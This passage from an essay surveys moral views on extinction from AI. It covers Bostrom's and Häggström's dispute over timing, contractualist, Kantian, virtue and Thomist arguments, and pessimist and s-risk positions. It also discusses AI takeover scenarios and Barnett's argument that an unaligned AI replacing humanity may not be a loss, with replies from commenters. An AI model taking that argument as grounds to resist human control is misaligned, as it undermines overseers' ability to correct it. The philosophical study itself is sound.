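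Häggström also complains that readers will conclude from Bostrom's paper that AI developers should hurry, while Bostrom can deflect objections by saying that he only followed one moral view to its conclusion. Häggström worries about how policymakers and company heads will use the paper.

Bostrom did warn in advance that his analysis does not on its own imply any particular policy, and that applies to the 97% limit as much as to the delays. In the online discussion he said that he would not defend the stance as correct, and described it as one possible "caucus in a 'moral parliament'", meaning one of several views that should have a say. But he also states without qualification that surgery is the right analogy, and offers his harbour slogan as a practical upshot. Häggström is right that many readers will remember those lines and forget the restriction to people now alive. That is a good reason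 to quote the paper carefully, but it does not show that the calculations are wrong.

### Lower risk and later AI are different aims

The risk is no less important under Bostrom's argument. In his simple model, cutting the risk by one percentage point without changing the launch date adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy (1% of 1,400 years). If AI left lifespans as they are, the same cut would add about five months. Someone who hopes AI will bring very long lives therefore has more reason than others to want it safe.

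The two views disagree about what to give up for safety. Suppose the risk is 10%. A year's delay means about 62 million people die who might have been saved. On the narrow person-affecting view, the delay is therefore worth it only if it lowers the risk by about 0.7 percentage points, or a little over 2 points with Bostrom's higher death rate. On the total view, a much smaller reduction is enough if the future is likely to be long and good, because the deaths during the delay are few compared with all the lives that extinction would prevent. The table compares three invented measures, assuming they have no other effects.

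| Measure | Only people now alive count, and AI would greatly extend their lives | Only people now alive count, and AI would not extend their lives | Total view, with a long and good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the risk by 0.1 points, no delay | For | For | For |
| Cuts the risk by 0.1 points, one year's delay | Against | For | For |
| Cuts the risk by 3 points, one year's delay | For | For | For |

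The views differ only over the second measure, and there a factual belief about medicine divides people who share the same moral view.

Both sides can support research on alignment, tests that reveal whether a system is dangerous, and rules that make companies act on the results. They can also support preparing for a short pause when AGI becomes possible, such as an agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the data centres are idle. The company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said that such tools do not yet exist, and Bostrom's plan depends on them as much as a more cautious one does. Research on ageing that does not rely on AGI would also help, because it saves people now alive and reduces what they lose by waiting.

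People with different moral views will disagree about a long moratorium that starts now, a permanent ban, or a tax on data centres whose main effect is to slow AI down. A donor who counts only people now alive can give to a laboratory that studies alignment without deciding when superintelligence should arrive. Before she gives to a campaign for a moratorium, she needs an estimate of how much each year of delay would reduce the risk.

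## Reasons from duty, character and religious tradition

Bostrom's calculations compare launch dates by how long people can expect to live, but they don't address who is entitled to choose the date. For many people that question comes first, because they judge acts by rights, duties, character or God's commands as well as by results. Such views may permit a person to take up AI risk as a cause, give her a reason to do so that other reasons can outweigh, or impose a duty that she would do wrong to neglect. Much depends on who she is, since the head of an AI company has a very different connection to the danger from that of a nurse who gives to charity.

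### Risking other people's lives

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it begins to lift and asks the family in the back whether he should jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. Häggström thinks three differences count against Altman: nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk, the stakes were far greater, and Altman had asked hardly any of the people he might be endangering.

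The difference in stakes is less clear than the other two, because the possible benefits of AI are also far greater than saving five minutes. If one of the passengers were having a heart attack, the family might tell the driver to jump, but they would still expect him to ask. A drunk driver wrongs the people he passes even if he gets home safely. Similarly, OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed, but that does not show that the company was entitled to take the chance.

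A right never to be exposed to any risk would forbid driving, so there has to be a threshold. Häggström would not object to a 1-in-10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. If releasing GPT-5 carried a one-in-a-million chance, the expected death toll would be 8,000. He thinks this should weigh heavily, but he won't forbid the release on that ground alone, because philosophers still dispute how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous harm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put his limit for AI development at a 2% chance of extinction. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because if every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. He puts the present risk at a double-digit percentage and thinks developers must show that the risk is small before they release anything.

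None of this requires a view about future generations. Häggström sees merit in longtermism but now considers it "an impractical detour" when AI might kill his readers and their families by 2030.

Consent is harder to apply to AI than to surgery. If everyone had a veto, one objector in eight billion could stop any large project, and the technological progress that made people rich would have been impossible. Without vetoes, though, some people must bear a risk they never accepted. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and the voters understand it. That would be much more legitimate than a decision by a few companies, but American voters cannot consent on behalf of Kenyans, and a majority cannot waive the rights of a minority.

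The people who build and release a dangerous system have a duty not to impose its risks on others, whether or not they can lower the total risk. An engineer may refuse to work on a system she thinks is reckless, even if the company will replace her within a week, because she objects to taking part herself. Governments have a related duty to protect people from reckless companies, as they do with chemical plants.

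The nurse is in a different position. A factory that poisons a river wrongs the people downstream, but she does not wrong them by giving her money to a malaria charity. She has some reason to help them, and since AI endangers her too, she is entitled to protest on her own behalf. If she pays for the company's products or owns its shares, she may also have a reason to stop. But the claim that she must donate to AI safety depends on a strong duty to prevent wrongs by other people, and most believers in rights accept only a limited one.

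### Comparing people one at a time

Contractualists give a more systematic account of what people owe each other. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as general rules of behaviour. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) describes two restrictions Scanlon places on reasons for rejecting a principle. Only individuals' own reasons count, so a group cannot combine its members' small complaints into one large one. Impersonal values, such as the beauty of a landscape apart from anyone's interest in it, do not count.

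The first restriction has a large effect on AI risk as a cause. Suppose a donor can either fund an AI project that lowers everyone's risk of death by one in a million or rescue 100 trapped miners who will otherwise certainly die. The AI project saves 8,000 lives in expectation, 80 times as many as the rescue. But for a person with 40 years left, it adds only 21 minutes of expected life. If the donor funds it, each miner loses the rest of his life. Nobody could reasonably reject a principle of rescuing the miners over the loss of 21 expected minutes, and this would be true even if there were only one miner.

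The table shows what happens when the AI project lowers the risk by larger amounts. The last column follows a compromise in which a claim counts toward the total only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim on the other side. The one-tenth threshold is an invented figure.

| Cut in everyone's risk of death | Lives saved in expectation | Gain for each person | All claims add up | Claims compared one by one | Only comparable claims add up |
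|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 21 minutes | AI project | Miners | Miners |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 2 weeks | AI project | Miners | Miners |
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 4 years | AI project | Miners | AI project |

The strict one-by-one method favours the miners even in the last row, where the AI project saves 800 million lives in expectation. This is very hard to believe, which is a good reason to prefer some form of the compromise. Under the compromise, a treaty that eliminated a 10% risk could take priority over the rescue, but a single donor's contribution, judged separately, could not, because it changes each person's risk by far less than one in a million. A contractualist may therefore think that governments must act on AI and that a private donor should help somebody in greater need.

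Some contractualists would consider the people who actually end up dying, instead of everyone's small chance of being one of them. This approach greatly strengthens the case for road safety. If better brakes lowered eight billion people's separate risks of death by one in a million each, they would almost certainly save about 8,000 people, each with as strong a claim as a miner. The approach helps the AI project much less, because extinction would kill everyone together, and in 999,999 cases out of a million the project would save no one.

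Donors rarely choose between reducing AI risk and rescuing trapped miners. A charity that hands out bed nets doesn't know which children would have died without them. If a net lowers a child's risk of death by 1 in 500, the child's claim to help is 2,000 times as strong as that of someone whose risk would fall by one in a million. That still favours the charity, but by much less than certain death favours rescuing the miners.

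The one-by-one method can also support launching advanced AI early, despite the risk of extinction. If AI companies impose a 10% risk of extinction, a typical person loses four years of expected life, and a company's lost profits are a poor reason to make her accept that. But a woman of 30 with a fatal disease might lose decades if the companies wait and only advanced AI could have cured her in time. Compared one by one, her claim is stronger than anyone else's. A contractualist can reply that endangering people needs more justification than failing to cure someone. The objection to reckless development then depends on the difference between harming and not helping, as it did in the argument from rights.

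### People who would never be born, and humanity itself

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, because a person who never exists bears no burden, and the loss of civilisation is not in itself a burden on any particular person. On this view, extinction caused by an AI system would be wrong because of what the system did to its victims. A contractualist might find nothing wrong with extinction if everyone freely decided to have no more children and nobody suffered as a result.

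Beard and Kaczmarek reply that contractualists need not exclude possible people. They draw on the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea that a good life is good *for* the person who lives it, even though it is not *better* for her than never existing. Most people think parents would wrong a child by having her if they knew her life would be nothing but misery, even though she would otherwise never have existed. If a bad life can give the child a complaint, it seems arbitrary to deny that a good life can give a possible person a claim.

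Finneron-Burns objects that if possible people could complain of not being created, almost everything would be wrong, since even everyday acts prevent someone from being born. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that possible people's claims may be of a different kind and may give way to those of existing people. This avoids Finneron-Burns's conclusion, but it also means that possible people's claims need not change the donor's choice between AI and the miners. Beard and Kaczmarek accept that a contractualist can legitimately deny that possible people have such claims.

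Frick (2017) gives a different reason to prevent extinction in *On the survival of humanity*. He thinks humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, somewhat as a great work of art is, and that the fitting response is to help it survive. Frick values humanity for things like language, moral understanding, art, science and a sense of history. Someone who responds to these in the right way will want humanity to last, but need not want there to be as many people as possible. People who deny that adding happy lives makes the world better can therefore accept his reason.

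In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns asks what exactly Frick thinks ought to survive. One can preserve the Great Sphinx without building more sphinxes, but humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones, so Frick must ask how many new people there must be. She also imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason, and a world in which everyone lives in misery. In both cases the species survives, but much of what made it worth preserving is gone. Frick agrees that the aim is for humanity to flourish, not merely to survive.

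This makes his reason more relevant to AI than a bare objection to extinction, because it also applies to a future in which AI systems run everything and people are alive but can no longer govern themselves or understand the world. It applies to everyone, whatever their nationality or age. Its strength is unclear, since many people think it would be terrible to let a cathedral burn down, but few think that each of them must pay for its roof.

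### Must there be rational beings?

A Kantian can readily condemn reckless AI development. Immanuel Kant held that people must treat rational beings as ends in themselves and never merely as means. A company that gambles with everyone's lives for its own profit appears to violate this. Its principle also fails Kant's test of whether one could want everybody to act on it, because if everyone took such gambles whenever they were profitable, humanity would soon die out and no one could profit from them.

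It is less clear that a Kantian must keep rational beings in existence. In a passage quoted in *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023), Kant writes that reason can develop completely only in the species and that nature may need an "immense series of generations" for this. But this claim about how reason develops does not imply that anybody has a duty to let the process finish. Kantian respect is owed to persons, and if there are no more persons, nobody is being disrespected. Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian, argues that we have duties to whoever comes after us, because they continue our species. Her argument explains why we should not leave our successors a ruined planet, but not why there have to be successors.

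A Kantian might instead appeal to the value of rational activity. The philosopher Owen Clifton has examined whether this value can explain why extinction is bad. As Queen's University summarises the problem, utilitarians usually say extinction is bad because it would prevent future happiness, but a huge dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, and missing out on the dystopia would matter far less. Rational activity may provide a better explanation, but only if a Kantian specifies what kind counts, because millions of clever officials could reason all day in the service of a tyranny. If what matters is people governing their own lives, the dystopia would contain little of it.

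For an ordinary donor, the most relevant part of Kant's ethics is probably the duty to help others. Kant thought everyone has this duty but may decide, within limits, whom to help and how much. A donor who never helped anyone would do wrong, but she may give to either AI risk or malaria work. AI risk is therefore a reasonable cause under this duty, though not necessarily the best one.

### Prudence, care and humility

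Virtue ethicists start from the kind of person one should be. The virtues most relevant to a dangerous technology are prudence, care for others and humility about what one can control. Häggström's paper gives two examples of what a lack of prudence might look like. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them found this very unlikely but ended their report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The test went ahead anyway. In 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 while saying that it was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks".

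The danger did not materialise in either case. But a prudent person who writes that more research is needed on whether something might kill everyone would normally wait for that research before going ahead. The physicists may be excused because they were working in wartime, and the risk from GPT-4 may have been tiny. A virtue ethicist can allow for such differences, which is an advantage over using a fixed threshold, but a company then has no number to aim at.

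Ord's idea of civilisational virtue applies the same judgement to humanity as a whole. Maheshwari's objection that humanity cannot make decisions as a group does not apply if we ask which character traits in individuals make a catastrophe more likely. Rosalind Hursthouse, a philosopher who revived virtue ethics, connects the virtues to what human beings need to live well as the kind of animal they are, which includes the continuation of the species. On her view, impatience would be a serious vice in people who control a technology that could end the species, even if it is harmless in a chess player.

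Virtue requires different things of people in different positions. A safety researcher who discovers that her employer has hidden a dangerous test result may need the courage to report it. A nurse who has read about AI risk shows prudence by taking it seriously when she votes, and generosity by giving some of her money to people working on it. She shows no vice by spending her life caring for patients instead of working on AI risk herself. Humility may count against doing that work. Someone who neglects her sick father for it because she believes humanity's survival depends on her is probably overestimating herself.

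### Sacrifices made by earlier generations

Ord's appeal to the past raises the question of whether the dead can have claims on us. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that they can. Earlier people gave up their lives, health and livelihoods for posterity. If humanity now chose to die out, it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile and so wrong them, even if everyone alive agreed.

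Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is a liver transplant. Michael shortens his own life by ten years to give part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger who is very ill through no fault of his own. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people feel that Jeff has wronged Michael. Kaczmarek and Beard conclude that when someone makes a great sacrifice she had no duty to make, the people who benefit owe it to her to make good use of it.

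Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, disputes this. One of her objections is that a beneficiary can betray a giver's trust only if the two had an agreement, and we have none with the dead. If she gave her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they would save it for their children's education, and they spent it on a new kitchen, she might be disappointed, but they would not have betrayed her. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours do betray her, but with an adequate excuse. In their view, the gift gave the neighbours a reason to use it well, but they may put their own lives first if using it well would require too great a sacrifice.

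Her other objection is that the argument assumes future people would benefit from being created. Kaczmarek and Beard admit the assumption but deny that they rely on any duty to the unborn. They argue that the good lives of future people matter because such lives make the sacrifices of past people more worthwhile. They also point out that many of us are grateful to those who prevented nuclear war, though we would never have been born if a war had happened decades ago. This gratitude is hard to explain unless our existence is in some sense good for us.

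The argument shows how someone who thinks nobody can wrong the unborn could still object to voluntary extinction, but it is a much weaker guide to choosing a cause. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that nobody can owe more than the original benefactor gave, and that the debt must be broadly compatible with a person's own interests and idea of a good life. People can also fulfil the debt in many ways. Humanity's survival would make the sacrifices of those who risked their lives to fight smallpox more worthwhile, but so would today's doctors using the lessons of that fight to eradicate another disease. So the debt gives everyone who has benefited a reason to protect the future, but not a reason to give to AI safety rather than to medicine.

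Knutzen also writes of "unfinished business", but he means that it would be a pity if humanity died out while projects that each generation builds on, such as science, still had so far to go. He does not think extinction would wrong the dead. He also rejects Ord's suggestion that past injustice is a reason to keep humanity going. He argues that if there are going to be people, they ought to make amends for slavery and conquest, but that this does not show that there ought to be people. His view gives anyone who cares about projects like science a reason to prevent extinction. Because the reason depends on further progress, it would not support creating a safe world that banned research for ever.

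### A Christian duty of care

Religious believers may have reasons of their own. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, works out what the theology of Thomas Aquinas implies about human extinction. He limits himself to cases in which humanity dies out through its own actions before any non-human intelligence has taken its place. He has three arguments:

- **Natural law.** Aquinas believed that people can recognise God's plan in their natural inclinations, including the inclination to have and raise children. Individuals may remain celibate, because the duty belongs to humanity as a whole. If humanity destroyed itself, it would fail in this duty completely and for ever.
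- **Humility.** Aquinas considered pride, in the sense of exceeding the limits God has set, the gravest of sins, and he thought decisions about life and death belong to God. A species that died of a technology it could not control would have badly overestimated itself.
- **The value of humanity.** Of all bodily creatures, only humans are made in God's image. Without them, creation would lose its most valuable part.

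Aquinas drew conclusions from these ideas that many Christians now reject, for instance about contraception and the use of animals. Riedener argues that they can reject those conclusions and keep the basic ideas, which are enough for his purpose.

AI developers do not intend to kill anyone, and Aquinas held that people may sometimes cause harm they foresee but do not intend. The good they aim at must be proportionate to the harm, and the harmful act must be necessary to achieve that good. Riedener thinks reckless development meets neither condition, because precautions would sacrifice little of the technology's expected benefit. He compares it to speeding through a pedestrian crossing to get to a faculty meeting on time. Aquinas also says that someone who kills by accident is guilty if he did not take due care.

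Riedener concludes from this that taking due care not to cause extinction is a strict duty, like the duty not to kill, so Christians cannot make up for neglecting it by being charitable in other ways. In his view, the duty holds even though extinction may be far off. He infers that Christians have strong reasons to donate to reducing existential risk instead of, say, disaster relief.

The last step is doubtful. Riedener mostly considers what humanity must do collectively. A parishioner who has never built anything dangerous has not failed to take due care, and if she gives money to prevent other people's recklessness, that looks like charity. Riedener notes that Aquinas thought charity should favour those closest to us, so the parishioner would again have to consider her sick neighbour. Riedener could answer that every member of humanity shares in its duty, as citizens share in a country's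 debts. But each citizen usually pays only a modest amount towards those debts, through taxes. The strict duty falls most clearly on Christians who develop AI or decide how to regulate it.

### Leaving it to God

Some Christians think that faith should make them less worried about extinction, because an all-powerful God who loves humanity may not let it perish. After the flood, he promised that no flood would ever again destroy all life. Riedener replies that trusting God doesn't stop Christians from taking precautions such as checking their brakes. Terrible things happen in a world governed by God, and the Book of Revelation describes nations gathering for war just before the end. Believers may take comfort in believing that everything has its place in God's plan, but they don't know the plan, so it doesn't excuse carelessness.

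Roser (2022), in *Effective altruism as Egyptian gold for Christians*, sees a tension because effective altruists try to take responsibility for results, whereas Christianity encourages people to let go of control and trust God. Riedener finds partial trust in God unstable, because God's existence would seem to call for either full caution or none. He doubts, for example, that it is acceptable for Christians to check their brakes half as often as atheists do.

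But the two can be reconciled if trust limits how much a believer feels she must take on, but not how carefully she works. A Christian engineer should test an AI system as thoroughly as an atheist would. When she has done her part, she may go home to her children without feeling that humanity's survival depends on her working through the night. An atheist can reach the same attitude, but the believer has an additional reason for it.

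A Christian reader commented under Leech's post that God may act in addition to human beings, so a Christian should worry somewhat less about extinction than an atheist does. Leech had suggested that believers could instead see the whole causal history of the world, including what people do, as God's action, which would leave their responsibility intact. If we take the reader's point as a claim about probability, someone who puts the risk at 10% and then decides there is an even chance that God would intervene should lower her estimate to 5%. Her work to reduce the risk is then worth half as much, but she still has a reason to do it unless she is certain that God will intervene.

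*A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk* argues that the right attitude toward humanity's long-term future has changed. When no generation could do much to affect that future, believers could simply trust God with it. Now that people are able to destroy it, believers have to trust God while knowing that their own choices matter. In the same way, Christians who trust God with the length of their lives also know that good choices about their health make a long life more likely.

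Riedener believes that people outside Christianity can accept versions of his arguments, because the main ideas are that humans have a proper role with limits and that they are especially valuable. The command to be fruitful and the idea that humans are made in God's image come from Genesis, which is Jewish as well as Christian scripture. But Jews have their own tradition of interpreting these texts and may not draw Aquinas's conclusions from them. People with no religion can believe that humanity has a special value, but they need another explanation of where that value comes from.

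Aquinas thought some acts are wrong whatever their results, so a Thomist cannot use every means of preventing extinction. A utilitarian, by contrast, might have to approve of murdering an innocent scientist if it lowered the risk enough. Riedener thinks this limit on Thomists causes little difficulty in practice, because research, treaties and safety measures do not normally require anyone to kill, lie or steal. A question that matters more for AI, and that he leaves open, is what to think if humans turned themselves into a non-human intelligence and left their own species behind. They might be abandoning the role God gave them, or fulfilling it by bringing a more perfect form of reason into the world.

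## Moral views on which extinction by AI is good, neutral or not the worst outcome

Riedener left open whether humans might fulfil their role by giving way to a more perfect form of reason. Some philosophers go further and think it would be no loss, or even an improvement, if humans disappeared and nothing replaced them. They could still oppose extinction by AI, because a system that wiped out humanity might do it cruelly and create a lot of suffering afterwards.

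### Dying out and being gone

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) imagines a superintelligent system that kills everyone on Earth within a week, by means nobody understands, and asks what would be bad about that. Torres doubts that this will happen but wants to know what different moral views imply if it does. "Extinction" can mean *going extinct*, the process in which people die or stop having children, or *being extinct*, the state of the world afterwards. The difference is like that between dying and being dead, since a person can dread the pain of dying without minding being dead.

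Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct is bad if it involves suffering or kills people early against their will. People disagree about whether the absence of humans afterwards is bad, neutral or good. On what Torres calls equivalence views, it adds nothing to how bad the deaths and suffering that led to it were. On further-loss views, it is bad in its own right, for instance because it rules out all future happiness, art and science. On pro-extinctionist views, a world without humans is better than one in which they survive.

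Most people in all three camps would say that a catastrophe gets worse with each death, and they disagree only about what happens when the last person dies. Equivalence theorists think the badness stops rising at that point, while pro-extinctionists think things start to improve. Further-loss theorists think the badness rises sharply. Derek Parfit thought the difference between 99% of people dying and everyone dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying.

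| How humanity ends | Equivalence views | Further-loss views | Pro-extinctionist views |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone violently | Very bad, because of the deaths and suffering | Worse still, because the future is lost too | Very bad while it happens, but a better world follows |
| AI kills everyone instantly and without warning | Bad only if a painless death harms the person who dies | Very bad, even if a painless death harms nobody | Usually wrong to bring about, but a better world follows |
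| AI persuades everyone, by honest argument, to have no children | Not bad | Very bad | Good, or at least better than continuing |

People disagree most about the last case. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

Torres mostly accepts an equivalence view and still wants to prevent extinction, because the violent deaths of eight billion people would be unimaginably terrible. Going extinct might also involve a kind of suffering that other disasters do not, because people could no longer comfort one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world.

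In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) complains that Torres gives no clear criteria for treating these three positions as the main ones. The obvious answer is that humanity's absence must be better than its continued existence, worse, or neither. But many people would say that which of these is true depends on how the future would have gone. Someone who expects a good future will side with the further-loss theorists, but she may change sides without changing her moral theory if she comes to expect a permanent tyranny.

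### Would it be better never to have lived?

Antinatalists think it is wrong to have children. David Benatar, the best-known of them, argues from an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. A person who exists has pleasures, which are good, and pains, which are bad. If she had never existed, the absence of her pains would be good even though nobody would enjoy it, but the absence of her pleasures would not be bad, because nobody would be deprived of them. Existing is therefore partly good and partly bad, while never existing has nothing bad about it. If this is right, being born harms everyone, and the world would be better with no people in it.

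Benatar's asymmetry would explain why parents wrong a child by having her if her life will be nothing but misery, but wrong nobody by not having a happy child. A simpler explanation is that only the miserable child is a victim of their choice. That explanation concerns what parents owe to people and has no bearing on whether an empty world is better. Benatar's argument also implies that a long and wonderful life with a single toothache is worse than no life at all, which is very hard to believe.

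Even someone who accepts Benatar's argument for human extinction should not welcome extinction by AI. Benatar distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second, in which people stop having children and live out their lives. He also thinks the last generation might be so miserable that people would be justified in having a few more children to make the decline gradual. Extinction through an AI takeover would be a killing-extinction with no gradual decline.

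Other pessimists rely on facts about the world. Torres notes that about 735 million people are malnourished, 712 million live in extreme poverty and an estimated 50 million live in modern slavery. All of this would end if humanity did. But these figures leave out everything that makes people glad to be alive, so they cannot show that life is bad on balance. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that the number of people who are well off may be rising at the same time. Torres replied that suffering counts for more than happiness. Even if it does, people can solve hunger and slavery without going extinct.

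Negative utilitarians think that only reducing suffering matters, however much happiness is lost. The usual objection is that they would have to approve of killing everyone instantly and painlessly. They can reply that any real attempt would probably cause terrible suffering and leave survivors in a ruined world. That is a good reason not to try, but it doesn't make approving of the killing in the imagined case any more acceptable. They could add a rule against killing, but then they would no longer think that only suffering matters.

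The German pessimist Eduard von Hartmann wanted humanity to survive and keep developing science and civilisation until it found a way to end all life in the universe. By his standards, an AI system that killed only humans would end this work too early.

### Does death harm the one who dies?

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to the person who dies, because once it comes she is no longer there to be harmed. His argument matters most in the second row of the table. If an AI system killed everyone in an instant, nobody would feel pain or fear and nobody would be left to grieve. Someone who accepts both Epicurus's argument and an equivalence view would see nothing bad about this.

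The standard reply is that death harms people by depriving them of the life they would have had. A woman of 30 who dies in her sleep loses perhaps 50 years of friendship, work and music. We can see that this is bad for her by comparing the life she had with the longer one she would have had, without finding a moment at which she suffers from the loss. An Epicurean who insists that nothing is bad for someone unless they experience it must also say that a painless death does not harm a healthy child.

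He also has to revise his view of other causes. Bed nets would be worth giving because they prevent fevers and parents' grief, but not because they add years of life. Bostrom's case for launching AI sooner would also lose its main support, since nearly all the gain Bostrom calculates is extra years of life.

An Epicurean still has reason to worry about AI, because few of the ways it might kill people are instant. In one of Torres's scenarios, the system attacks with drones and pathogens while food supplies, finance and government collapse. People would be ill, hungry and terrified before they died, and Epicurus's argument about death does not apply to that suffering.

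### Animals harmed by humans

Some people would welcome human extinction for the sake of other species. The forum post *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* reports their argument that civilisation has done immense harm to nature and probably won't stop soon, so humans should be allowed to die out. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", holds this view. It asks people not to have children and rejects any method that would cause suffering or cut lives short. The Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group, calls for killing everyone, but Torres finds that most environmental pro-extinctionists oppose this.

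The case that human extinction would be good is strongest for someone who thinks that animals' suffering matters as much as people's. Humans do vast harm to animals every day. Someone with this view might conclude that human extinction would be bad for eight billion people but good for a far larger number of animals.

But it matters that AI would be the cause. Forests might grow back if humans slowly stopped having children, whereas an AI system that had killed humanity for resources could go on to use the forests, oceans and animals too. In Torres's first scenario, the AI harvests the atoms in human bodies, and it would have no obvious reason to spare the bodies of other animals.

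The argument also combines concern for species and ecosystems with concern for individual animals, and the two can conflict. A wild planet may satisfy someone who values species and ecosystems, but someone who cares about individual animals has to consider hunger, parasites and disease in the wild, which only humans can do anything about. People could treat some of these diseases, and they could also stop farming animals. Campaigns to get hens out of cages reduce the harm of farming without human extinction. A pessimist may answer that people will never do enough, or that they will take their farms to other planets, but these are predictions about human behaviour and could be wrong.

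The same forum post mentions the cruder argument that humanity deserves extinction as punishment for its atrocities. Most of the people punished would not have committed those atrocities, and many would be small children.

### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Other people think some futures would be worse than no future. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction* (Knutsson, 2025) discusses s-risks, which are risks of severe suffering on a scale far beyond everything that has happened on Earth. A civilisation that spread through space might create huge numbers of beings able to suffer, perhaps more intensely than anyone can now. A war between powers with advanced AI could be especially dangerous, because one side might threaten torture and carry out the threat.

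Knutsson doubts that positive value exists, but he does not want his argument to depend on that, so he starts from the ethics of imposing risks. A driver may go slightly faster than is safe for pedestrians to get someone to hospital for urgent treatment that would prevent chronic pain, but not just to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls gains like the more intense pleasure "pure benefits", meaning that they do not reduce anything bad.

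He applies this to a future full of happy people. They would not be suffering if nobody created them, so creating them is a pure benefit. But trying to create them might instead lead to a future full of misery. The victims would probably not be the people who would have been happy in the good future, so they would be harmed by a gamble that they never agreed to and could not have won.

Knutsson concludes that we should generally try to prevent extinction only in ways that also reduce the risk of large-scale severe suffering, or at least do not increase it. He sees nothing bad about a lifeless planet. He would treat involuntary extinction like any other mass death, so ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because more people die, not because nobody is left.

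The distinction between relieving suffering and adding pleasure is plausible, but it may also count against having children. Every child might suffer terribly and cannot consent to the risk. If her happiness also counts as added pleasure rather than relief from suffering, ordinary parents do something similar to what Knutsson objects to. He accepts part of this, since he describes not creating people as an exceptionally effective way of sparing them disasters. Most people would rather conclude that good lives can justify some risk of bad ones. They might still agree that it takes a great deal of happiness to justify a serious risk of torture on a planetary scale.

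For someone who shares Knutsson's priorities, the effect of preventing extinction depends on what would follow extinction. Suppose a project lowers the chance of a fatal AI takeover by one in a million. If the chance of astronomical suffering is 2% in a future run by humans and 5% in one run by the AI, the project lowers the chance of such suffering by 3 in 100 million. If the percentages are swapped, it raises the chance by the same amount. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. An asteroid that wiped out humanity would leave no civilisation to cause suffering, so on this measure alone, stopping it could only make things worse.

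Some measures look good whichever figures are right. Knutsson favours avoiding AI arms races and great wars, keeping sadistic and ruthless people out of power, and designing AI systems with safeguards against the worst outcomes. All of these could also make extinction less likely.

### If AIs took humanity's place

The total view usually gives the strongest reason to prevent extinction, because so many future lives are at stake. But it counts well-being regardless of who has it. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (Barnett 2024) argues that this undermines the usual case for delaying AI. An asteroid would leave the universe without a civilisation, whereas AIs that replaced humanity would probably build one. If those AIs flourished, a total utilitarian could not count the future as lost.

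If well-being consists of good experiences, the argument works only if the AIs are conscious. Barnett thinks they may well be. Humans and octopuses are both probably conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. This suggests that consciousness is not a rare accident. Several leading theories explain consciousness by how a brain processes information, and a machine might process information in the same way. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips might enjoy making them, much as some people enjoy owning a luxury watch.

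He also doubts that humans would do much better than AIs by utilitarian standards. Few people are utilitarians. Most spend their money on themselves and their families, and they would rather preserve wild places than fill them with happy beings. AIs trained on human writing would probably pick up human moral ideas, and might act on them at least as often as humans do.

Nobody knows whether such AIs would be conscious. If there is a 50% chance that they would feel nothing, and their future would otherwise be as good as ours, a takeover would halve the expected value of the future. But a civilisation that kept control of its AIs might also consist mostly of machines, and Barnett expects that whether those machines are conscious will depend on economic efficiency. Doubts about machine consciousness therefore count against a takeover only to the extent that humans would take more care than the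 AIs to make sure that machines are conscious.

A commenter named Ryan, who works in the field and admitted that he might be biased, thinks they would. He expects most of the future's value to come from deliberate attempts to create good lives, which could use computing power far more efficiently than economic activity that creates lives as a by-product. Two agents who want to create good experiences might still disagree about which ones are good, so that by one agent's standards the other achieves only a hundredth as much. Ryan expects thoughtful humans to end up closer to his own views than AIs would. Barnett replied that an AI's selfish pleasure counts as much as pleasure that someone creates out of altruism, and that there might be many more AIs than humans.

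Another commenter, Rohin, offered a simple model. Suppose there are a million sets of values compatible with human moral concepts, and that humans hold a thousand of them, including his. An aligned AI gives each of the thousand equal weight, so his values get 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds its own random selection of *S* sets. The chance that his set is among them is *S*/1,000,000, and if it is, it gets a weight of 1/*S*. Its expected weight is therefore

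*S*/1,000,000 × 1/*S* = 1/1,000,000

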